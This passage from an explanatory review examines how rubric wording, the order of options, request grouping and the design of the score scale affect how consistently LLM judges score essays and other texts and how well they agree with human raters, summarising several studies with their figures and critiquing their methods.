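Mirzakhmedova and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 with both the experts' original definitions and simplified versions that the team had written for students. These models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current judges. GPT-3.5 gave mostly medium ratings with the expert definitions but tended towards high ratings with the simplified ones. PaLM 2 was less sensitive to the wording. Its ratings under the two sets of definitions agreed at an alpha of 0.77, and their distribution resembled that of the human ratings.

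Running each prompt again would not have revealed that the wording changed the ratings, because a model can rate consistently under each of two wordings even when its ratings differ between them. GPT-3.5's agreement with itself across repeated runs was 0.73 with the expert definitions and 0.76 with the simplified ones, and PaLM 2's was nearly perfect with both.

GPT-3.5 also agreed more with the experts when it had the experts' definitions, and more with the students when it had the students'. PaLM 2 generally agreed more with the experts, whichever definitions it had. Its best alpha was 0.71, for appropriateness and global relevance. Across the models and prompts, alpha ranged from 0.06 to 0.71 for appropriateness and from 0.08 to 0.62 for credibility. On both kinds of sufficiency, GPT-3.5 disagreed systematically with the experts. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues calculated all these figures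 only on arguments where the three experts, or the three students, had given identical ratings. Such arguments are probably easier to judge, so agreement may be higher than it would be on the full collection.

The simplified prompt changed more than the wording, so GPT-3.5's two skews can't be read as pure instability. It merged the issue and the stance into a "conclusion" and called the argument "reasons". It also made at least one criterion easier to meet. The experts' definition of local acceptability requires a premise to be "worthy of being believed", whereas the simplified version reads "The reasons are individually believable: they could be true." Plenty of doubtful claims could be true, so a careful human reader would also give more high ratings under the second definition. The students did rate more generously than the experts, though they also had less training. The experiment doesn't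 separate the effect of the easier criterion on GPT-3.5's ratings from the effect of the wording alone.

A judge can also fail to respond when the definition changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, in which the researchers reversed the meaning of the rubric criteria and left the conversations and responses unchanged. A judge that followed the rubric would have reversed its verdict every time, but the verdict reversed in only 16.8% of the cases with responses from Gemma and 32.2% of those with responses from LLaMA. Some of these failures may be due to faulty reversals, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, though the researchers checked them by hand.

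If essay judges behave similarly, stable scores after a paraphrase are weak evidence that the judge applied the rubric, because it may have scored the essays on general impression under both wordings. A researcher can test for this by pairing each paraphrase with a reversal, for example by changing a rubric that rewards counterarguments into one that penalizes them. If the judge is applying the rubric, its scores should change after the reversal but not after the paraphrase.

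## The order of score levels and criteria

Reordering a rubric changes none of its words. Each description keeps its number, so a shuffled rubric asks for the same marking as a tidy one, and the scores should not move. Order is therefore a cleaner test of stability than paraphrasing. Here is an invented rubric for organization in three orders:

| Listed 1 to 5 | Listed 5 to 1 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
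| 1 = no visible order | 5 = clear order throughout | 3 = order clear in places |
| 2 = order hard to follow | 4 = mostly clear order | 5 = clear order throughout |
| 3 = order clear in places | 3 = order clear in places | 1 = no visible order |
| 4 = mostly clear order | 2 = order hard to follow | 4 = mostly clear order |
| 5 = clear order throughout | 1 = no visible order | 2 = order hard to follow |

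### Score levels as answer options

A judge reading one of these lists must pick which of five options fits the essay, much like a student answering a multiple-choice question. Language models sometimes prefer an option because of its position. For instance, a judge comparing two answers may favour whichever comes first, so researchers usually swap the answers and ask again. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, looked for the same preference in lists of score levels.

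Ordinary scoring does not reveal such a preference, because if a judge usually picks the fourth option on a 1-to-5 list, the texts may deserve a 4. Xu and colleagues therefore had each judge score every text ten times, using five rotations of the ascending list (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and five of the descending list. Across the ten orders, each score appears in each position twice. A judge that chose by content alone would therefore pick each position 20% of the time, whatever scores it gave.

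The judges were six open-weight models, two each from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families. None of the texts were essays. Two of the four datasets, HANNA and SummEval, have human ratings. The team used 96 stories by human writers from HANNA, and four models' summaries of 100 news articles from SummEval. MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench each supplied 320 chatbot replies. The table shows how often each judge picked the first and last places on the two human-rated datasets.

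| Judge | Stories, first place | Stories, last place | Summaries, first place | Summaries, last place | Strength of place effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.52 |
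| Gemma 3 27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.72 |

Given the same prompts, GPT-OSS 20B favoured the first option and Gemma 3 27B favoured the last. GPT-OSS 120B was close to even. GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 3 27B each had a consistent preference across all four datasets, while the preferences of the other three judges varied by dataset. For example, Gemma 3 12B favoured the last option on stories and summaries but the first on Vicuna-Bench.

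The last column comes from a statistical model in which the chance that the judge picks a level depends on the text, the judge's general tendency to give that score, and the level's position. The column shows the standard deviation of the position effects, averaged over the four datasets. A value of 0.72 means that moving a level to a position one standard deviation more favoured roughly doubles the odds that the judge picks it. At 0.15, the odds rise by about a sixth.

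When score levels are always listed in the same order, a judge's preference for a position in the list can look like leniency or severity. A judge that favours the last position would tend to score high when the list ascends to 5 and low when it descends from 5. A judge that favours the first position would tend to do the opposite. Reversing the list could therefore raise one judge's scores and lower another's.

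There is less evidence from essays. Hong and colleagues saw QWK fall sharply after they reversed the rubric, but this could come from an overall shift in scores as well as from a change in how the essays ranked. For other texts, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which Xu and colleagues cite, had already found that the order of score levels can affect correlation with human scores.

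Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the preference by changing the prompt. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference, and turning the list into continuous prose strengthened the preference by about 20%. Adding worked reference points at both ends of the scale weakened it by a third, the largest reduction from the five changes they tried. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 had no visible effect.

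The number of levels also affected the preference, which was strongest with either two levels or nine for five of the six judges. On stories and summaries, Gemma 3 27B's preference rose by roughly half, from about 0.15 with five levels to 0.22 with nine, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Its overall five-level figure is lower, at 0.11, but that averages all four datasets, while the nine-level figure covers only stories and summaries.

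### Averaging over a few orders

Averaging a text's scores over the ten balanced orders cancels the model's preference for certain positions in the list, because each score appears in each position equally often. To test whether averaging also improves agreement with human ratings, Xu and colleagues compared three ways to use ten requests per text: ten balanced orders, ten random orders, and the plain 1-to-5 list ten times.

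Balanced orders gave higher Pearson correlations than the repeated list in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and human-rated dataset, by 0.018 to 0.083. In the other four, the difference was too small to show which was better. Random orders never differed from balanced ones by more than 0.015, so shuffling the list is enough and there is no need to construct the rotations.

A few orders provide most of the gain. Three balanced orders captured 70% of the gain from ten, and five captured 87%. Running the list in the same order ten times captured only 8%, because repeated runs at temperature 0 are nearly identical.

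Averaging scores over the two orders can separate essays that tie under one of them. Suppose a judge favours scores listed later, and that 3 and 4 are about equally likely for one essay, while 4 is by far the most likely for another. With the ascending list, both essays get a 4. With the descending list, the first gets a 3 and the second still gets a 4, so their averages are 3.5 and 4. Averaging would also cancel a shift that raised every essay's score equally, but such a shift doesn't affect correlation. Averaging therefore improves agreement only to the extent that order affects some texts more than others, and it helps little when a judge has almost no preference for position.

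Xu and colleagues conclude that averaging over orders helps agreement mainly for strongly biased judges, but their figures fit this only roughly. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B gained on both datasets, as expected. However, Gemma 3 12B, which had the second-strongest place preference, gained nothing on the stories, while Qwen3.5 27B, which had a much weaker one, gained 0.076. Trying three orders on some marked essays is therefore a better way to find out whether the extra requests are worth paying for than measuring the judge's place preference.

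The top-scoring candidate can change on many items even when correlation changes little. In MT-Bench, Vicuna-Bench and SummEval, each item has four candidate texts. Switching from the repeated list to the average over balanced orders changed the top candidate on 15% to 41% of items. For GPT-OSS 120B, the judge with the weakest preference, the figure was still 21% to 38%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to variation on individual items. Ties may explain some of it, because one list at temperature 0 gives mostly whole-number scores, so several of the four candidates will often share the top score. Averaging over ten orders breaks those ties, which can count as a change in the top candidate even when the judge never preferred the original one.

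### The order of the criteria

Xu and colleagues separately tested the order of criteria in prompts that asked for scores on several at once. They rotated the criteria as they had rotated the levels, using six criteria for the stories and four for the summaries. The judge saw a short description of each criterion and a range from 1 to 5, with no list of levels, and returned only the scores.

In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended on the criterion's position in the order. On a five-point scale, the gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and dataset, and reached 0.80 for Qwen3.5 9B on one criterion for summaries. For stories, the same judge scored engagement 0.52 points above its average when it came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth.

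Averaging over orders of criteria brought the scores clearly closer to human ratings in six of the twelve combinations. GPT-OSS 20B improved the most, with its correlation with human ratings on the stories rising from 0.20 to 0.29. Random and balanced orders again gave correlations within 0.02 of each other.

The reason a criterion's position matters is less obvious than for a score level, because the judge does not choose among criteria. One plausible reason is that a language model generates its reply in sequence, so each score depends on the ones before it. Moving a criterion down the list therefore also changes which scores the judge has already given. The rotations do not separate the influence of those earlier scores from an effect of position alone. The confirmation bias that Huynh and colleagues suspect in Llama would produce the same pattern.

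*Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) gives a similar explanation for its findings on student essays. GPT-3.5's scores on different criteria nearly always correlated at 0.8 or more, whereas OpenAI's later model o1 and human teachers distinguished more between the criteria. Both models are now old, but the difference between them suggests that the severity of the problem can vary from model to model.

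### One reply or several

The obvious remedy is to ask for each criterion in a separate request, so that no earlier score is in view. Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, tested this on long academic texts. Their collection holds 141 literature reviews by 51 graduate students writing in English as a second language, at an average of 1,321 words. Teachers and research assistants with experience in English teaching scored them from 1 to 10 on nine criteria, from the choice of sources to academic vocabulary. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B then scored them in three ways:

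- all nine criteria in one request, with one reply
- one criterion at a time within a single conversation, so that earlier scores and comments stayed in view
- nine unconnected requests

Scores from unconnected requests tended to agree best with the human raters' scores, especially compared with those from the single reply. But each model gave fairly similar scores in all three arrangements, and Wang and colleagues call the overall effect limited. One of their measures counts two scores as matching if they differ by no more than one point, and both human and model scores clustered around their averages, so a half-point shift could go unnoticed.

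The comments changed far more than the scores. GPT-4o's comments averaged 65 tokens per criterion in the single reply, 347 in the conversation and 381 in unconnected requests, and the number of writing problems mentioned per comment rose from 2.1 to 5.0 and then 6.1. The other two models showed much the same pattern. A student who wants feedback therefore gains a lot from separate questions, even if the scores barely change. The models gave each score before its comment, so a longer comment could not have influenced the score given with it.

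For texts other than essays, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judging a whole list of true-or-false criteria at once with judging each criterion independently. Judging them together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also led the small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, to mark more criteria as satisfied, especially near the beginning and middle of the list. GPT-OSS 20B's judgments changed much less.

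Agreement with human marks may not capture the benefit of scoring each criterion separately. Sunkavalli measured halo, the tendency of a rater's overall impression to influence the scores on separate criteria. For example, an examiner who likes an essay's argument may overlook its spelling. The measure is the correlation that remains between criterion scores after a statistical model accounts for essay quality, rater severity and criterion difficulty. Six of the cheaper judges scored 125 Brazilian essays on five criteria. Their median halo was 0.31 when they gave all five scores in one reply and 0.16 when each criterion had a separate request, and it fell for five of the six.

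This was an exploratory test on one set of essays. Some of the fall may also be due to chance rather than overall impressions. At Sunkavalli's temperature of 0.7, random variation can slightly raise or lower all five scores in a single reply together, whereas it affects each score independently when the scores come from five separate requests. Requesting all five scores in one reply several times and averaging the results would remove most of this shared variation and show how much halo was left.

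Separate requests therefore seem worth the extra cost when someone will read the criterion scores as a profile of strengths and weaknesses. If only the total counts, the evidence for paying several times as much is weak. Huynh and colleagues' mixed results for separate requests are consistent with this.

### Whether criteria act independently

Scoring each criterion in a separate request keeps the model from seeing its earlier scores, but it doesn't guarantee that a grammar score measures grammar. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) reports cases in second-language writing where a model's scores for overall quality correlated more strongly with human scores for a criterion than the model's scores for that criterion did. GPT-4.1's overall scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores for complexity, while its complexity scores correlated at 0.85. For Qwen 2.5 and a criterion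 called willingness, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.46.

One explanation is halo in the judge. Another is that the human scores on different criteria were strongly correlated, so overall quality predicts every criterion well. Both may be true, since skilled writers tend to do most things well and human raters show halo too.

Human scores on different criteria do not always correlate so closely. In *ICLE++* (2026), human raters scored persuasive essays on ten criteria, and most pairs of criteria correlate only weakly. Overall quality correlates at 0.72 with argument persuasiveness and at 0.50 with thesis clarity. Among the language criteria, sentence structure, vocabulary and technical quality form the clearest cluster, and weaknesses in these three plausibly occur together. A judge whose scores on all ten criteria rose and fell together would miss distinctions that these raters made.

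Sunkavalli leaves open whether judges have more halo than human raters. The first comparison, between judges on the Brazilian essays and trained raters on ASAP essays, suggested that they might. The second put judges and raters on the same two ASAP essay tasks and found the reverse. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on one task and 0.37 on the other, while the human raters ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. But the same raters' halo ranged from 0 to 0.26 when the analysis left the judges out, so the measure depends too much on who else is included to settle the question.

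Huang and colleagues instead looked for the criteria inside 25 base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. They used 75 responses from BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of academic English for college students, in three tasks: short answers of about 47 words, emails of about 117 and essays of about 214.

A model internally represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. To find out how a model represents grammar, the researchers took 26 good responses and had Llama 3.3 70B damage the grammar of each without changing anything else. They did the same for the other criteria, which gave 104 damaged versions, and two trained raters correctly named the damaged criterion every time. Each criterion's direction is the average difference between the activations for the intact responses and those for the versions damaged on that criterion.

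In the two longer tasks, the directions for different criteria were partly separate. After a correction for noise, the similarity between grammar and vocabulary was 0.49, where 1 means the same direction and 0 unrelated. The similarity between grammar and the relevance of the argument was slightly negative. In the short answers, the directions for grammar and spelling were indistinguishable, perhaps because a text with damaged grammar also tends to look misspelled.

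Huang and colleagues then added a direction to a model's activations while it scored a damaged response, a technique called steering. The direction matching the damaged criterion, such as the grammar direction for damaged grammar, raised the score by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, which is 1.7% of the matching direction's effect. The difference should have been larger if the criteria worked as separate controls. The advantage was 8% for the quarter of cases with the most reliably measured directions and 1.9% for the seven models that agreed best with human raters.

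The direction for argument relevance was the most distinct but had no detectable effect on the score, while the direction for spelling and punctuation, a surface feature, had the strongest effect. A model can therefore encode information about a criterion without using it to score.

This does not prove that the criteria merge, because the models gave only one overall score. An examiner who marked grammar and vocabulary completely separately and added the two marks would also show no advantage for the matching criterion, since an extra point for vocabulary raises the total by the same amount whether or not the grammar is damaged. The experiment does show that steering cannot repair a specific fault in the overall score. Testing whether a model can assess grammar alone would require steering it while it gives a separate grammar score.

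The models are also very different from those people use as judges. The largest has about 10 billion parameters, none was instruction-tuned, and the median correlation between their scores and human scores was 0.41. Each direction is based on only 5 to 12 pairs of texts. The human marks were overall marks, so Huang and colleagues could not tell whether the models blur distinctions that raters make or reproduce the raters' halo effect.

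### Where the essay goes, and how many at once

Scores may depend on whether the rubric comes before or after the essay, because most language models process text strictly from left to right. A rubric placed first can affect how the model processes the essay, whereas one placed after it is processed only just before scoring. No experiment on essays appears to have isolated this choice. Xu and colleagues put the list of levels after the text and the list of criteria before it, and found order effects in both lists, but they did not compare the two placements.

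More is known about putting several students' work into one request, which saves money because the instructions appear only once. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested this on short science answers, with 25 answers per request and five models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. They graded 2,000 answers, then shuffled them into new groups and graded them again. After the shuffle, 11% to 22% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions changed, compared with 4% to 8% after harmless edits such as renaming the answers' labels or rewording the instruction.

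A standard measure of how well the grades separate correct from incorrect answers changed by at most about 0.03 between single and grouped grading, because grouping removed about as many errors as it introduced. A grouped procedure could therefore pass a check against human marks even though a student's grade depended on who else was in the group.

Most of the variation came from the answer's own position and the order of the other answers. Which answers were grouped in the same request also mattered, and reshuffling within a group cannot remove the variation this causes. After a majority vote over nine orders, more than half of the changed decisions remained, in these answers and in a second set of social media comments. The models responded both to the other texts and to the grades they had already given.

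Star ratings for reviews, an easier task, were much steadier, with 3% to 4% of decisions changing. Essay scoring is closer to the ambiguous tasks, but Xie and Alanwar did not test essays, and few people would put 25 of them into one request. They recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time and saving money by caching, in which the provider stores the model's processing of the shared instructions and reuses it. Caching works only if those instructions come first, which is a practical reason to put the rubric before the essay.

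Grading students one after another in a single conversation has a similar effect. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), a study of software engineering courses, scores given this way differed significantly from those given independently. Grading the class in reverse alphabetical order did not significantly change the overall level of the scores. However, the scores from the two orders agreed only moderately on individual students (ICC = 0.53), less than repeated attempts by one of the models, Grok, agreed with each other.

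## Range, step size, labels and direction of the score scale

A score scale has a range, a step size, labels and a direction, and people often change several of these at once. Someone who moves from "1 to 5" to "0 to 100" widens the range and allows more values. They usually drop the verbal labels too, because a hundred levels are too many to describe. An experiment can show which property affected the scores only if it changes one and keeps the others fixed.

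| Property | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0 to 5, any fraction allowed | 0 to 100, any fraction allowed |
| Number of permitted values | 1 to 5 in whole points | 1 to 5 in half points |
| Verbal labels | A number from 1 to 5 | One of five phrases from "very poor" to "excellent" |
| Direction | 5 = excellent | 1 = excellent |

None of these changes affects what counts as a good essay. If a judge formed one opinion of an essay and then expressed it on whatever scale the prompt named, scores from different scales would agree after conversion. The usual conversion puts every scale on a range from 0 to 100:

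converted score = 100 × (score − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Converting a score to a scale from 0 to 100 depends on the original scale's lowest value as well as its highest. A 3 becomes 60 if the original scale runs from 0 to 5, but 50 if it runs from 1 to 5.

### Preferred numbers and unused values

Language model judges give the same essay proportionally different scores on different scales. One possible reason is that they learn from their training text how people use each scale. Three stars out of five is a passable review, while 60 out of 100 is close to a fail in many schools. A model that has learned these conventions would give a middling essay a 3 out of 5 but something like a 75 out of 100. This explanation is unproven, but it is plausible and fits the scores that judges give.

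In *CBEval*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) had a model grade 1,000 student essays on a scale of 1 to 100. The grades bunched on multiples of five, and across their experiments the most common grade was 65. They don't name the model or the essay collection used in the essay test, so the result shows that bunching occurs with essays but not how common it is.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found the same bunching around different numbers in an earlier experiment on news summaries, reported in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. They collected 64,000 scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 100. Most fell between 70 and 100, with 90 and 95 far more common than neighbours such as 92. The models hardly used the values from 1 to 60, which they note often go unused in school marking too. A 100-point scale may therefore offer few usable values.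 For example, a judge that kept to multiples of five from 60 to 100 would have only nine.

A model's preferred numbers distort scores most when they are just below the top of the scale. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by having OpenAI's GPT-5-mini score the same answers on many different ranges. The prompt asked for one number within the range and included no rubric. On a range from 6.0 to 7.0, the model gave the maximum in 77.9% of cases. On an equally wide range from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was still 7.0, at 58.5%, but 7.0 now converts to 80 out of 100 instead of 100. On average over six benchmarks, 81.5% of the converted scores differed by more than 10 points from the score the same answer received directly on a 0-to-100 scale.

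Awkward decimals did not cause this harm on a range from 1.3 to 2.04, where the figure was 12.1%. The judge often gave 2.0 on that range, but 2.0 is so close to the top that it converts to about 95 out of 100.

Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a perfect answer brought scores on the 6.2-to-7.2 range closer to those on a 0-to-5 scale, though less so for open-ended work. Kim and colleagues measured the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points between the two scales. The instruction cut that share from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard's user requests. Listing every permitted value helped less, leaving the share at 93.7% on Arena-Hard. An essay rubric that describes the top level gives the judge similar information, but these experiments did not include full rubrics.

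Scores also shifted between ordinary ranges, not only with unusual ones such as 6.2 to 7.2. The material closest to essays came from WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. GPT-5-mini wrote 555 pieces for it and then scored them.

| Range | Average converted score | Pieces that moved by more than 10 points from their 0-to-5 score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 89.9 | |
| 0 to 10 | 84.5 | 9.0% |
| 0 to 100 | 85.9 | 14.1% |
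| 0 to 1000 | 86.3 | 15.7% |
| −5 to 5 | 91.4 | 14.1% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 79.9 | 42.7% |

The 5.4-point fall from the first row to the second may occur because a five-point scale with whole-number scores has nothing between 80 and 100. A judge can give a piece with a small flaw 9 out of 10, which converts to 90, but on the five-point scale a lenient judge will give it 5, which converts to 100. If a little over half of the pieces got 5 out of 5 but 9 out of 10, the average would fall by about this much. Each of those pieces would move exactly 10 points, so none would count in the last column.

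Kim and colleagues ran each range only once, so some of the changes in individual scores may be random. Random variation is unlikely to explain the lower averages, however, because it would largely cancel out over 555 pieces.

Judges differ greatly in their sensitivity to the range. On science and mathematics questions with definite answers, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points between the 0-to-5 and 0.74-to-1.48 ranges, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 94.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 70B was also the judge that agreed best with human raters in Kucia and colleagues' essay experiments, so good agreement on one scale does not guarantee stability on another. The share also varied with the language of the instructions. For GPT-5-mini on Arena-Hard, it was 28.8% with English instructions and 53.8% with Korean ones.

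GPT-5-mini's scores put eight writer models in the same order on six score ranges, both for mathematics problems and on Arena-Hard. The two narrowest ranges did lower the Arena-Hard averages by nearly 10 points, and several of the weaker writer models lost more than the others.

### Ranges of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100

Kim and colleagues' range experiment had no human ratings, so it cannot show which range produces better scores. Li and colleagues collected human ratings on three ranges that people use in practice. Six language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B) scored 5,497 items from six benchmarks on all three ranges. Twelve graduate students scored 150 of the items, 25 from each benchmark, on the same three ranges, with at least a week between sessions. None of the items were student essays.

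The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the average of the twelve humans and the average of the six judges.

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Decisions in moral dilemmas (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity of short texts (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
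| Truthfulness of answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot replies (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues conclude that agreement is closest overall on a 0 to 5 scale and weakest on 0 to 10, but 0 to 10 did best on MT-Bench and 0 to 100 did best on sentence similarity. The figures for all 150 items also overstate the judges' agreement on open-ended text. The ICC rises when items differ widely, and a pool that mixes toxic posts, moral dilemmas and sentence pairs is bound to vary more than a set of similar texts. Essay scoring is more like the summaries and chatbot replies, where agreement was between 0.46 and 0.58.

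This experiment tests the range of the scale but provides little evidence about step size, because Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every range. A rater could give 3.7 out of 5, so the 0 to 5 scale was not limited to six levels. Its advantage may not carry over to a prompt that asks for a whole number. The printed judge prompts mention decimals only for MT-Bench and SummEval, so the judges may have kept to whole numbers on the other benchmarks, and the experiment may not fully separate range from step size.

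The weak result for the 0-to-10 scale may be due as much to the human raters as to the judges, because the humans also changed scale. The ICC among the six male raters was 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, compared with 0.904 and 0.898 on the other two. Among the six female raters, it barely changed. The judges' agreement with the men fell from 0.839 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.751 on the 0-to-10 scale, while their agreement with the women fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. A teacher whose essays already have marks from 1 to 6 instead needs to bring a judge as close as possible to those fixed marks.

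The samples are also small for differences of this size, and Li and colleagues report no confidence intervals. With 25 items, a standard approximation for correlations puts the 95% interval around MT-Bench's 0.570 at roughly 0.24 to 0.78. The differences between ranges are more certain than this because every range uses the same items, but probably not certain enough to show that 0.570 is really better than 0.517. A temperature check also gives a sense of the noise. Gemini's agreement with the humans on the 0-to-100 range varied from 0.704 to 0.784 across four temperatures, a wider spread than the gap between the best and worst ranges in the last row of the table.

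The choice of judge affected agreement with the humans more than the range did. On 0 to 5, agreement was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral 7B, whereas changing the range never changed any judge's agreement by more than 0.072. Only GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek did best on 0 to 5. Llama did equally well on 0 to 5 and 0 to 100, and Gemini and Mistral did best on 0 to 100.

Li and colleagues also measured how consistent each judge's scores were across the three ranges. Averaged over the judges, the ICC was 0.958 for moral dilemmas and 0.949 for toxicity, but 0.740 for MT-Bench, where Llama reached 0.868 and Mistral 0.479. They interpret the low figure as a sign that the scale changes how a judge applies the criteria to ambiguous texts. That may be right, but the judges ran at a temperature of 1 and the comparison includes no repeat run on the same range, so some of the disagreement would probably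 have appeared without any change of scale.

### Step size and ties

A scale with few permitted values produces many ties. When GPT-5-mini scored 2,284 answers from 0 to 5 in the range experiment, it gave 78.9% of them a 5, so at least 62% of all pairs of answers were tied. Many of those answers were correct solutions to mathematics problems, and essays should tie less often. But ties are a problem wherever scores have to separate similar texts, as when they are used to choose the better of two essays or as a training reward.

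Stureborg and colleagues tried finer scales for this reason. They had GPT-4 score the SummEval news summaries, 16 for each of 100 articles, on five scales. The table gives the correlation (Kendall's tau) between GPT-4's scores and expert ratings, averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The first results column uses one score at temperature 0, and the second uses the average of ten scores at temperature 1.

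| Scale | One score | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, whole points | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 5, with "weak" or "strong" added | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| 1 to 5, in thirds of a point | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10, whole points | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100, whole points | 0.383 | 0.379 |

The first and third rows test step size most cleanly because the range stays the same. Allowing thirds of a point raised the correlation from 0.339 to 0.413. Widening the range from 1–10 to 1–100 lowered the correlation, which makes sense if the judge leaves most of the hundred values unused.

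When ten scores are averaged, the scales hardly differ, though whole points from 1 to 5 do best. Averaging breaks ties, as it did with reordered score levels. A finer scale may therefore help single scores mostly by breaking ties, which repeated runs can also do on a coarse scale. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of averaging, because the temperature also changed. On the 1-to-10 scale, the average of ten did worse than a single score at temperature 0. Weighting the scores by their probabilities would have avoided the higher temperature, but GPT-4's provider did not give access to the probabilities.

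Smaller steps help only if the judge can make finer distinctions. On the 1-to-100 scale, GPT-4's single scores for coherence correlated with the experts' scores at 0.463, the best result for coherence on any scale. Its fluency scores correlated at 0.308, the worst result for fluency on any scale. The difference between an 83 and an 84 may therefore be real for coherence but close to arbitrary for fluency.

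On SummEval, Stureborg and colleagues got their best single-score result with a 1 to 10 scale, while Li and colleagues got their weakest agreement with a 0 to 10 scale. The two findings are compatible. Stureborg and colleagues measured only the order of the summaries and used whole-number scores from one judge, so ties mattered a lot. Li and colleagues allowed fractions and averaged six judges, which left few ties for a finer scale to break. Their ICC, unlike Kendall's tau, also falls when judges score consistently higher or lower than humans.

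### Words instead of numbers

The second row of the table above uses the same thirds of a point as the third row, but expresses them in words. GPT-4 answered "strong 4" or "weak 5", and the researchers converted these to 4.33 and 4.67. In this experiment at least, the verbal form made the scores less accurate, with a single-score correlation of 0.369, compared with 0.413 when GPT-4 wrote the decimals itself.

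*Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) compared four scales: 1 to 5, 1 to 10, five labels from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and yes or no. The judges were GPT-3.5 and four open 7-billion-parameter models, all old by now. These models rated 1,000 texts for each of four qualities, including helpfulness and conciseness. Scores from 1 to 5 agreed better with scores from 1 to 10 than with the labels, even though the labels also had five levels. Yes-or-no answers agreed poorly with scores from 1 to 10 on every quality.

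Two problems weaken the case against labels. With every judge except Mistral, the labels and the yes-or-no scale also gave less consistent results across repeated runs of the same prompt, so part of the disagreement between numbers and words may be random variation in the verbal answers. The labels also fitted the task badly, because the prompt asked for a rating of a response and gave no statement to agree or disagree with. Labels such as "poor" and "good" would have been a fairer test.

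Most essay rubrics pair numbers with descriptions of what they mean, and the judge still returns a number. The results of Lee and colleagues are therefore no reason to remove the descriptions. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested a related change to the symbols that stand for the levels.

### Reversing the scale

Most scales use high numbers for good work, but some do the opposite. German schools, for example, mark from 1 (very good) to 6. A language model will misapply a reversed scale like this if it associates high numbers with quality instead of following the rubric's descriptions.

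Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, from the same university as the range experiment and with some of the same researchers, tested this by reversing the meaning of the numbers. That is different from listing the levels from 5 down to 1, which changes their order on the page but still leaves 5 as the best score. In the reversed version, 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor. To compare the two sets of scores, the researchers turned the reversed ones round again:

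remapped score = (lowest value + highest value) − reversed score

On a reversed 1-to-5 scale, the remapped score is 6 minus the score the judge gave. A summary that deserves a 4 on the normal scale should get a 2 on the reversed one, which remaps to 6 − 2 = 4. If a judge gives the summary a 4 on both scales, its reversed-scale score remaps to 2.

The simplest measure is flip agreement, the share of texts whose normal and remapped scores are identical. But a judge that often changes its mind will have low flip agreement even if direction makes no difference to it. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal prompt a second time and measured how often it gave the same score. They subtracted one from the other:

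deficit = repeat agreement − flip agreement

A deficit of zero means that reversing the scale changed no more scores than running the same prompt again. Four of the seven judges on SummEval illustrate why the correction matters:

| Judge | Repeat agreement | Flip agreement | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
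| gpt-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |

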